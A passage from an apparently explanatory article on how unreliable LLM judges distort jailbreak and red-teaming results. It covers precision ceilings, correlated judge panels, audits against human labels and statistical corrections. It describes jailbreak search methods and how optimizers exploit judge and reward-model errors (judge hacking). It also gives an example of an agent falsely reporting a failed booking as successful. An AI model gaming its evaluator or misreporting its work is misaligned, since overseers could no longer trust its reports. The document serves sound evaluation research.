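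Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repeating requests without any jailbreak. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and sampled 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, at a setting that makes its replies more random. They counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although the two figures come from different judges.

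A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would also flag at least one response in 98% of 392-try runs on a flawless model. A count of requests with at least one flag can't distinguish a target model that misbehaves 1% of the time from a judge that wrongly flags 1% of responses.

The 63% and 98% figures assume that the judge's errors are independent across tries. If the target model gave the same reply 100 times and the judge always gave it the same verdict, the chance of any false alarm would be 1%. The average number of false alarms would be the same, but they would come in batches of 100.

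### A ceiling that more searching can't raise

Searching longer may not make up for a mediocre judge. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows why it doesn't in a related setting. A language model writes programs until one passes a set of tests, and the tests sometimes pass a wrong program. More attempts make it more likely that some program will pass, but they don't make the tests stricter. The share of passing programs that are wrong therefore limits the procedure's accuracy, even with unlimited attempts.

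Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, turns this argument into an exact formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer. To apply it to a search for flaws, put "real flaw" in place of "correct answer". The search samples some outputs, picks one of the flagged ones at random and reports it. If the judge flags nothing, the search reports nothing, which counts as a failure. The chance that it reports a real flaw is

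S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

where

- N is the number of outputs sampled;
- p is the base rate;
- τ is the chance that the judge flags a real flaw;
- f is the chance that it flags an acceptable output;
- a = τp is the chance that an output is a real flaw and the judge flags it;
- s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the judge flags an output at all.

The part in the large brackets is the chance of getting at least one flag, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The other part, a/s, is the judge's precision. S can approach a/s but never exceed it. With the rates from the million-output example, the search gets there quickly:

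| Outputs sampled (N) | Chance that they include a real flaw | Chance of at least one flag | Chance that the reported output is a real flaw (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 64% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 50,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | 0.9% |

After 50,000 outputs, the search has almost certainly produced a real flaw, but it is no more likely to report one than it was after the first 1,000.

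The ceiling applies to a single reported finding. A team that reviews every flag will keep finding 90 real flaws per million outputs as it samples more, but it must also read 9,999 false alarms per million. If f is 0, then a = s and the ceiling is 100%. AddressSanitizer comes close to f = 0 for memory errors, which is why a fuzzer can run for weeks without giving its users too many false alarms to review.

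Missed flaws also lower the ceiling. When real flaws are rare, halving τ roughly halves a/s, just as doubling f does, and more sampling can't undo this. A search can make up for missed flaws by sampling more only when f is 0. But τ is an average over all real flaws. If the judge never recognizes some kind of flaw, τ is 0 for that kind, and no number of samples will reveal it, even when f is 0.

The formula also takes p and f as fixed for a given task. Across many tasks, precision can get worse as the search continues. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with rates based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In their example, 58% of programming tasks are easy, and each attempt at one succeeds 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These rates imply that 16% of programs that pass on the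 first attempt are wrong. The share rises to 42% when the first pass comes on the second attempt, and to 58% when it comes on the third. The easy tasks drop out early, so a task that is still unsolved is probably hard.

The same thing can happen when a search for flaws tests each behavior on a list until its first flag. If the target model often gets a behavior wrong, the search will probably find a real flaw early. The behaviors still unflagged after many tries are mostly ones that the model handles well, so late flags are more likely to be false.

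Stroebl and colleagues also found that when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computation. In a search for flaws, the corresponding penalty is the time that reviewers and developers spend on a false report.

### When more judges lower precision

By the Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result, a majority vote is almost certain to be right if there are enough voters, they decide independently, and each is right more than half the time. If these conditions hold, taking the majority answer from one judge asked repeatedly, or from several judges, should remove most of the errors.

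But as Barr and colleagues note, repeated queries help only if the oracle is more likely to be right than wrong about the particular output it is judging. Suppose a judge is always right about 90% of outputs and always wrong about the rest. Asking it about each output 101 times will leave its accuracy at 90%.

Iyengar models this by giving each output its own number q, the chance that one call to a judge flags it. Let T₁ be the share of real flaws that a single call flags, and T_k the share that a majority of k calls flags, where k is odd. F₁ and F_k are the corresponding shares of acceptable outputs. Taking a majority of k calls lowers the precision ceiling exactly when

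F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁

Voting does harm if it multiplies false alarms by a larger factor than it multiplies real findings. This condition doesn't depend on the base rate. Iyengar's model assumes, however, that the calls on an output are independent once its q is known.

One of Iyengar's examples, again with real flaws in place of correct answers, has a base rate of 40%. Among the acceptable outputs, 60% look suspicious enough that each call flags them with probability 0.75, and each call flags the other 40% with probability 0.05. One call therefore flags 47% of the acceptable outputs, while a majority vote over very many calls flags 60%. If every call flags the same 90% of real flaws, voting can't find any more of them, so the precision ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

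In a second version, the acceptable outputs are the same but every real flaw has a q of 0.6, so a single call flags 60% of the flaws and a large majority vote flags all of them. The ceiling rises from 46% to 53%, even though voting adds as many false alarms as before.

Both outcomes occur with real judges. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single call with a majority vote of nine multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong answers by 1.05 and of correct answers by 1.03, which meets the condition for harm. The chance of submitting a correct answer changed only slightly, by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, voting multiplied the acceptance rate of wrong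 answers by 0.75 and of correct answers by 1.07, and the chance of submitting a correct answer rose by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidate answers per question.

A panel's size is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence it provides. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate the effective number of judges as

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Ten independent judges would have an average error rate with a tenth of the variance of a single judge's, and correlation makes the reduction smaller. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. Its ρ was about 0.21 and its n_eff about 3.5. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited panel with this correlation would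 be worth fewer than five independent judges.

A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was much more accurate, but its members' errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been with independent errors, and n_eff was 1.4. Using different providers made little difference. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. That weakens the advice in *Agentic Security* to get an independent check from another provider, at least for the strongest models. A rule or a different kind of evidence seems a better choice for that check.

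A more independent panel can still be less accurate, though. Hossain and colleagues formed a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models with an n_eff of 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel, which had an n_eff of 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found that the best single judge outperformed the panel, because the other judges mostly repeated one another and diluted its vote.

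An average correlation also does not show which judges fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of the panel, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

### Keeping the highest score

Many searches use a judge that scores each output, such as from 1 to 10 for how harmful a reply is, and keep the highest-scoring output. The judge's precision across all its flags is then no longer the relevant figure.

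Suppose 90 out of 1,000 outputs score 8 or 9, and 60 of those are real flaws. Another ten score 10, but only two of them are real, because the judge gives its top mark to a certain kind of lurid but harmless story. A search that reports a random output scoring 8 or more will report a real flaw 62% of the time. With enough samples, a search that reports the highest-scoring output will almost always report one that scores 10, and only 20% of those are real flaws.

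Iyengar proves this in general, again assuming the outputs are independent draws from a fixed source. On a scale with a limited number of scores, the chance of picking a real flaw approaches the precision among outputs with the highest score that ever occurs. On a continuous scale, it approaches the precision at the upper end of the range, if precision settles to a single value there.

Picking the answer with the top score can also work better than choosing at random among the answers that the judges accepted. Iyengar tested this with a score that combines many weak judges. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct for 86% to 93% of problems, compared with about 81% for the random choice. On GPQA, however, it was correct only about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

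It is hard to predict which way this will go, because a labeled sample contains few outputs with extreme scores. In an exercise with software-engineering agents, Iyengar's forecast of the success rate was 5 points too high when it used the measured extremes of the scores, and 7 points too low when it used a normal curve in their place.

### Severity plus error

Suppose the severity of a flaw matters in the search. Each output has a true severity V, the judge makes an error X, and the score is U = V + X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this sum in the training of language models, where U is the reward the model receives. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Two of the paper's theorems concern plain selection, which keeps only the items whose score exceeds a threshold t.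 They describe what happens to the average V of those items as t rises.

In the simplest case, V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since they have the same distribution, they contribute equally to a given score on average, so the expected severity is half the score. An output with a score of 6, for example, has an expected severity of 3.

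The search is still useful when the chosen output's score is twice its severity, because sampling more outputs still finds worse flaws. The most severe of 1,000,000 random outputs will have a severity V of about 4.9 on average. The output with the highest score will have a score of about 6.9 and a severity of about 3.4. With 100 outputs, its severity would be about 1.8.

A heavy-tailed error changes this. A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose V is still standard normal, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x³. Calculating the average severity of the outputs above each threshold gives:

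| Score must exceed | Average severity, normal error | Average severity, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

With the heavy-tailed error, selection helps at first, but raising the threshold further makes the results worse. An output could score above 10 by having a severity of 9 and a small error, but fewer than one output in a billion billion is that severe, while one in a thousand has an error above 10. Almost every output with a very high score is therefore an ordinary one whose severity the judge greatly overestimated.

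Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns for broad classes of distributions. The average V of the selected items grows without limit if X is independent of V, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and the chance that X exceeds t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance that it exceeds t as t increases. The normal distribution satisfies this last condition.

The result for heavy tails also assumes independence and a finite mean for V. X must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means roughly that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. Extreme values of V must also be sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Under these conditions, the average V of the selected items is, in the limit, the same as the average V of all items, so the search does no better on average than random selection.

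If V and X are not independent, thin tails give no guarantee. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal and the judge makes no error on the clear cases, where V is below −1 or above 1. For outputs in between, its error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. This judge is unbiased at every severity, but the highest scores still go to the in-between outputs, because an error of 6 is much more common than a severity of 6. As the threshold rises, the average severity of the selected outputs goes to 0.

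This example seems more worrying than the heavy-tailed case, because we can easily imagine a judge that is reliable on obvious cases and erratic on borderline ones. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models (models that score replies during training) and found them mostly consistent with thin tails. They think independence is the assumption that probably fails in practice. They also note that a judge with a limited scale can't have heavy tails in the strict sense. Iyengar's result about the top of the scale applies more directly to a score from 1 to 10.

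### When the search adapts

These results describe a search that samples from a fixed source and then selects from those samples. Most automated red teaming instead changes the prompts that scored well and tries again, so each new output depends on the judge's earlier verdicts.

In the million-output example, suppose the judge's false alarms are all crime fiction, which makes up 1% of the acceptable outputs. A random sample will contain little crime fiction, but on average it will account for 111 of the first 112 flags. A search that builds on its first flag will therefore probably produce more crime fiction. The judge's false-positive rate on the outputs it receives could then rise from 1% to nearly 100%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

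Adaptation can also help, which is why people use it. If the search starts from a real flaw and half of the variations are also real flaws, the base rate rises from 0.01% to 50%. With its original error rates, the judge would then have a precision of about 99%. The ceiling a/s, calculated from the rates at the start, holds in neither case. The outcome depends on whether the search moves toward real flaws or toward the judge's mistakes, and at the start of this example the mistakes are 111 times as common as real flaws among the flags.

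A fuzzer such as afl also adapts, by mutating inputs that reach new code. But AddressSanitizer's alarms don't become less reliable as the inputs get stranger, so afl has almost no false alarms to build on.

Repeated variations also break the assumption that outputs are independent. If a judge flags fifty variations of one harmless story, the result is closer to one false alarm than to fifty pieces of evidence. Iyengar acknowledges that the formula doesn't model near-duplicate candidates and that they may bias its predictions, especially when N is large.

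Even without this feedback, a judge's error rates can depend on where the outputs come from. Chouldechova and colleagues note that some jailbreaks append nonsense strings to a request, which may confuse the target model into giving garbled replies that judges mistake for successes. Such a jailbreak could appear to work better only because f is higher for its outputs. Error rates can also differ between target models. In one of the paper's calculations, two models each misbehave on half of the requests, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge could still report failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

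Iyengar found a similar effect with tests of computer programs. Among 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the standard tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. For judges that give a score, adjusting the threshold for each model removed the effect, but a pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust. A more capable attacker might likewise produce harmless outputs that look more like flaws, although Iyengar didn't test this.

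The results about tails are fragile for a related reason. Random sampling seldom reaches the judge's largest errors, but an adaptive search can move directly toward them. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran an optimizer that altered text step by step to raise a reward model's score. It found only modest gains, but they note that a stronger method might find more. Later experiments with adaptive searches have shown judge hacking directly.

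Iyengar advises measuring a judge's errors again whenever the source of the outputs changes. In an adaptive search the source changes at every step, so error rates from a standard benchmark may be out of date by the time the search ends. A team can still estimate the precision of its results by having people label a random sample of the outputs the search flagged. This estimate doesn't require independent errors or thin tails, but the labels must be correct, and it doesn't cover flaws the judge missed.

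## Audits of judges against human labels

Researchers measure a judge's errors by having people label some of the same outputs and comparing the verdicts. Several audits report that a judge matches the human labels on about 90% of outputs, while one with more than 6,600 labels reports that judges do little better than chance. Much of this difference arises because the audits covered different kinds of output and different questions about them.

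### An audit of flagged outputs

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. They sent these requests to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, using five search methods. One method repeated the request unchanged, one had a second language model rewrite it, and one made small random changes over up to 10,000 tries. The other two optimized a string of extra text, one using a judge's score as feedback.

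A judge called StrongREJECT then scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labeled only the outputs that scored above 0.5. The labelers used a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. They rated whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. The team labeled 2,370 outputs itself and hired labelers for another 4,272. It reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

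Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. One passage gives 6,442 labels, but the two batches add up to 6,642, the figure in the abstract. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. The counts are also consistent with the paper's remark that outputs become scarcer as the harm rating rises.

StrongREJECT's precision on these outputs was therefore about 22%, so nearly four in five of its flags were false alarms. This may be the most useful number in the audit for anyone running a search, but the swapped percentages obscure it. The figure pools search methods and models that contributed different numbers of outputs, so it doesn't give the precision for any one of them.

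The team then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard 3. It used 2,746 of the labeled outputs, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and search method, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some results use AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

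| Search method | Target model | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 45% accuracy |
| Plain request | Gemma 27B | HarmBench classifier | 58% accuracy |
| Optimized string, judge's score as feedback | Llama 3.1 8B | JailJudge | 0.48 AUROC |
| Optimized string, no feedback from a judge | Llama 3.1 8B | JailJudge | 0.64 AUROC |

The two AUROC figures are JailJudge's lowest and highest on Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold a judge uses to separate harmful from harmless, so changing the threshold wouldn't improve it. Outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge than those from the larger ones.

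### What "near chance" describes

According to the paper, judges perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" on average, in a test that used only outputs StrongREJECT had already flagged. Half of the outputs in the balanced set were harmful, so StrongREJECT would be right exactly 50% of the time on that set. Another judge with the same strengths and weaknesses would score about the same, even if it handled most outputs well.

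Suppose a search produces 10,000 outputs and the first judge flags 1,000 of them. If a second judge labels 55% of the flagged outputs correctly and 99% of the rest, its accuracy across all the outputs is 94.6%, but an audit of only the flagged outputs would correctly measure 55%.

The result does show that the four judges add little to a flag that StrongREJECT has already raised, so using one of them as a second judge would do little to filter out false alarms. Their errors also overlap. Three of them had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%, but only between 17% and 30% on outputs that all the other judges got wrong.

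The audit is a reasonable way to study false alarms, but it can't show how many real flaws StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labeled the outputs it passed. The team explains that most of those were refusals or irrelevant text, so labeling them would have used up the budget on easy cases.

The same filter affects the finding that human-rated harm stayed roughly flat as the searches progressed. If a search turns more refusals into compliant replies as it continues, the number of flagged outputs will rise, but the average harm among them may not change. The paper's appendix gives a similar explanation, that the filter probably removed many refusals and the searches seem to overcome refusal without making the content worse. The flat ratings show that later flagged outputs were no more harmful on average than earlier ones, but not whether harmful outputs became more frequent.

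The team also checked whether agreement among the judges predicts correctness. For each output, it calculated 1 − H(q), where q is the share of judges that call the output harmful and H is the entropy in bits. With four judges, the score is 1 if they all agree, 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. Average agreement on a request didn't reliably predict accuracy, and on several of the 100 requests the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong.

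### Success rates and easier requests

The usual success rate counts a request as a success if the judge flags at least one reply. The team corrected these rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the method that made random changes over thousands of tries had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

The multiplication is rough because it ignores how many replies to each request were flagged. At a precision of 22%, if the flags are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 71% for five flags and 92% for ten. The team therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request. This helps less if the outputs are near-copies of each other.

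Another of its proposals is to test only on requests that judges handle well. Keeping the best 41 of the 100 requests raised average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a caption. The individual judges' accuracies don't settle which figure is right. The team chose the 41 requests by the judges' accuracy and then reported accuracy on the same labels, so part of the improvement may be luck. At 70%, judges are still wrong three times in ten on a balanced set of doubtful cases. An easier benchmark also covers fewer of the flaws that people care about. The proposal for simpler objectives, which has the same lead author, has the same drawback.

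### The same judge on a different sample

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested the HarmBench classifier on 596 outputs that no judge had filtered, each labeled by three people. The classifier matched the human labels on 90.1% of them. The outputs came from HarmBench's own validation set for the classifier, so they may favor it.

Gao also tested three small general-purpose models with a short prompt asking whether the reply complied with the harmful request. The table gives each judge's precision and recall (the share of real flaws it flags, also called sensitivity). The last column is calculated from Gao's published rates and counts. About 45% of the outputs were harmful according to the majority of human labels.

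| Judge | Precision | Recall | Outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The failure rate measured on the same 596 outputs ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Gao didn't tune the prompt, so its wording may partly explain the low recall. But a study that reported only Qwen2.5-7B's 94% precision would hide the fact that this judge misses five out of six flaws.

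Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the effect of sampling more directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained 150 small models to test whether models with the same training data share the same weaknesses. Their judge was WildGuard, a classifier that labels whether a reply is a refusal. In their first audit, two of the authors labeled 1,200 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and resolved their disagreements before comparing their labels with the judge's.

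In the audit sample, 40% of the replies were deliberately taken from cases where WildGuard disagreed with a second judge, Qwen3Guard. WildGuard's accuracy was 75.8% on this sample and 88.0% after each reply was weighted by how common its type was among all the outputs. Both figures use the same judge and labels, so the 12-point difference comes entirely from the sampling.

WildGuard was right about 40% of the time when the two judges disagreed, and 91% to 95% of the time when they agreed. Agreement therefore helped predict whether WildGuard was right, unlike in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. One likely reason is that this sample still contained the easy cases, which judges tend to agree on and get right.

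The second audit supports the worry about inflated success rates. Chang and colleagues labeled 400 replies to jailbreak prompts, including replies that the judge, WildGuard, had passed. WildGuard counted 54.9% of the replies as failures to refuse, nearly twice the 29.7% in the human labels. Its recall was 97.7% and its precision 52.8%. Even so, it was right about 80% of the time, well above chance.

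These errors did not change their main conclusion, that models that shared a pretraining run failed on more of the same prompts than models that shared only their data. Correcting for precision changed the difference between the two correlations only from 0.173 to 0.168. A judge can therefore be useful for finding the prompts that make a model fail even if its estimate of how often the model fails is badly wrong.

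### Reading a high agreement figure

Many papers include a small audit to justify their choice of judge. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 replies, half of which it had labeled unsafe and half safe. It made one error among the replies it labeled unsafe and 13 among those it labeled safe. The paper concludes that its harm rates are "mild under-estimates".

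How far a judge's errors distort the reported rate of unsafe replies depends on how many replies it calls safe. Suppose it flags 10% of 1,000 replies. If the audit's samples are typical, 99 of the 100 flagged replies are unsafe, but so are 13% of the 900 it passed, or another 117. The true rate would be 21.6%, more than double the reported 10%. Results from a sample balanced by the judge's verdicts need this kind of reweighting before they can be applied to all the outputs.

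A reported "false positive rate" can also mislead if it is calculated over all replies instead of only the acceptable ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports 86.7% agreement on 270 replies, with a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but it divides the 10 wrong flags and 26 missed flaws by all 270 replies. The usual corrections require dividing the wrong flags by the number of acceptable replies and the missed flaws by the number of real flaws, which makes both rates about 13%.

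Raw agreement can be high by chance if most outputs get the same verdict. If 90% of replies are harmful and a judge flags 90% of replies at random, it will agree with the correct labels 82% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will be 0. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of mental-health conversations, a judge agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

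### Clear questions and unclear ones

Agreement depends on the question as well as the sampling, and judges do better when the text contains a definite answer. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), GPT-4.1 matched the majority of three people on 93.8% of 225 cases when judging whether a reply refused an unsafe request. Its agreement ranged from 80.0% to 96.4% on measures of whether the reply showed an understanding of the danger. *IndicSafe* (2026), which tested models in South Asian languages, found a kappa of 0.71 between GPT-4o and people on harmful instructions, but 0.56 on ambiguous prompts.

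Specific written criteria seem to help judges agree with people. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a judge decided whether a reply committed a specific violation from a rubric. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9%. *Chain of Risk* (2026) used a written set of failure types and found that, on 80 balanced examples, judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. Neither audit compared its rubric with a vaguer one on the same outputs, so neither isolates the effect of the wording.

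Human labelers may also apply the same rule differently. In a third set of 1,200 labels by Chang and colleagues, one author labeled 322 replies as harmless compliance and the other only 114. In 152 cases, one chose refusal and the other harmless compliance, and the same author chose refusal in 145 of them. The study counts any compliance as a failure to refuse, so this difference changes the measured failure rate. Resolving each case by discussion produces a single label, but another pair of people might have agreed on a different boundary.

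### When the answer isn't in the text

Some flaws are hard to judge because the evidence is outside the record the judge sees. For example, an AI agent may write a convincing confirmation of a booking that failed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with actual outcomes instead of human labels. In its customer-service test, a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state, while the judge sees only the conversation and the agent's actions.

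Quinn and colleagues tested a judge on 62 runs, 52 of which had failed. With a generic rubric, the judge passed 9 of the failures. They then had a language model revise the rubric repeatedly, using other runs with known outcomes, and with the revised rubric the judge passed 6. That is a third fewer, though they describe it as about half as many, and the difference could easily be chance. With either rubric, the judge passed only 2 of the 10 successful runs. Marking every run as a failure would have been right 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the generic rubric and 77% for the revised one.

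The problem was worse in a simulated shopping task, where the judge passed 23 of 47 failures under one rubric and 22 under the other. The judge was the same 7-billion-parameter model that had acted as the agent, so a stronger judge might do much better.

The judge sometimes missed failures even when evidence of them was available. In one run, the booking system returned an error because the payment amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The generic judge passed the run with high confidence. A judge using the revised rubric, which required it to check for errors and confirm that the request had gone through, caught the failure. When a program can check the database, though, there is little reason to use a judge.

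### Correcting a measured failure rate

If an audit gives a judge's error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening can correct its counts. Let sensitivity be the share of real flaws that the judge flags, and specificity the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. The flags then come from two sources:

share flagged = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

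Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 3% of outputs and has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The estimated base rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. With 99% specificity, the estimate would be 2.2%. With 97%, it would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for every flag. With 96%, it would be negative, which means at least one input is wrong.

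A small audit can't distinguish these cases. If people label 200 outputs acceptable and the judge wrongly flags four of them, a 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from about 95% to 99.2%, and the estimated base rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.5%. If the judge wrongly flags 40 of 2,000 acceptable outputs, the range for the base rate narrows to between 0.3% and 1.7%. Both ranges assume that the sensitivity is exactly 90%.

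Human labels may not be accurate enough for this either. The example depends on the difference between specificities of 97% and 98%, whereas the people in *EUDAIMONIA* disagreed with each other on 11% of cases. If labelers miss a few real flaws, the judge's correct flags on those outputs count as false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the share of outputs it flags. They recommend labeling a small pilot sample first, then using the remaining labels to estimate whichever error rate contributes more uncertainty. When flaws are rare, this is nearly always the false positive rate.

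With the error rates in the example, the judge's uncorrected count of flaws is too high if the base rate is below about 17% and too low if it is above that. The same judge can therefore overstate how often a good model fails and understate how often a bad one does.

Correcting a judge's estimate with human labels can give a less precise result than using the labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, correcting the judge in the example with 1,000 randomly chosen human labels would give a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Counting the flaws directly in those 1,000 outputs would give about 0.3. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a large collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone, though one judge was accurate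 enough on an easier benchmark.

### Choosing a correction

Gao and the other audits multiply the flagged share by precision, which removes false alarms but doesn't add missed flaws. To add those, the result must be divided by sensitivity. For Chang and colleagues' second audit, 54.9% × 52.8% / 97.7% gives 29.7%, the human figure. They could skip the division because their judge missed so few flaws. For Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's test, the estimate was 8% when the true figure was 45%, and multiplying by precision would lower it further.

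Because precision depends on the base rate, precision measured on one batch of outputs may not apply to the next. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate remains valid when the base rate changes, provided that the judge's error rates on real flaws and on acceptable outputs stay the same. This condition often fails in a search. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes to features such as the style of a model's output could raise a judge's false negative rate by as much as 24 percentage points, and a search that rewrites its prompts may easily change the style of the replies.

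Prediction-powered inference takes the share of outputs the judge flags and subtracts the judge's average overcount in a random sample with human labels. It doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. If the judge flags 3.0% of all outputs, and in a sample of 1,000 it flags 31 while people find 12 flaws, the estimate is 3.0% − (3.1% − 1.2%) = 1.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, if the labeled outputs are a random sample of the ones under study. If the base rate differs between the labeled outputs and the ones under study, the estimate can be biased.

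### One calibration for two models

Because human labels are expensive, evaluators may want to measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this reuse on questions with known answers. Two judges graded the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice biology questions, where a positive verdict means that the judge considered the answer correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

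| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts already favored the wrong model, and the shared calibration made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. Both estimates from the shared calibration had confidence intervals that excluded zero, so they would have looked reliable to a reader.

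This happens because the specificity in the formula cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another with the same error rates, leaving the raw difference divided by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). When J is between 0 and 1, the correction enlarges the raw difference but can't change its sign. For Qwen's answers, J was 0.382 with Mistral Large as the judge and 0.528 with Gemma 4 31B, and dividing the raw differences by these numbers reproduces the shared estimates almost exactly. For Gemma's answers, J was only 0.094 and 0.181, so the judges could barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

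Separate calibrations removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful, with one running from −64 to +53 percentage points. The prediction-powered estimates, from a version of the method that adjusts the judge's weight, had the right sign but were about three times too large.

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether it differs before sharing a calibration between them. This check would have given a clear warning for biology. On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the check found no clear difference in J, yet the shared calibration still showed Qwen ahead by 5.7 to 8.9 points. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest difference in how a judge treats their answers can determine which appears better.

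## Experiments in which the judge steers the search

When a judge's scores determine which prompts a search tries next, the search can drift toward prompts that lead the judge to make mistakes. Judge hacking means raising the score by exploiting those mistakes instead of finding more flaws or more serious ones.

The same thing can happen when developers train a language model with a reward model. They usually build the reward model from replies by an earlier version of the language model. As *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) explains, training can then move the language model toward replies on which the reward model is less reliable, and further training amplifies the errors.

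### A known gold score

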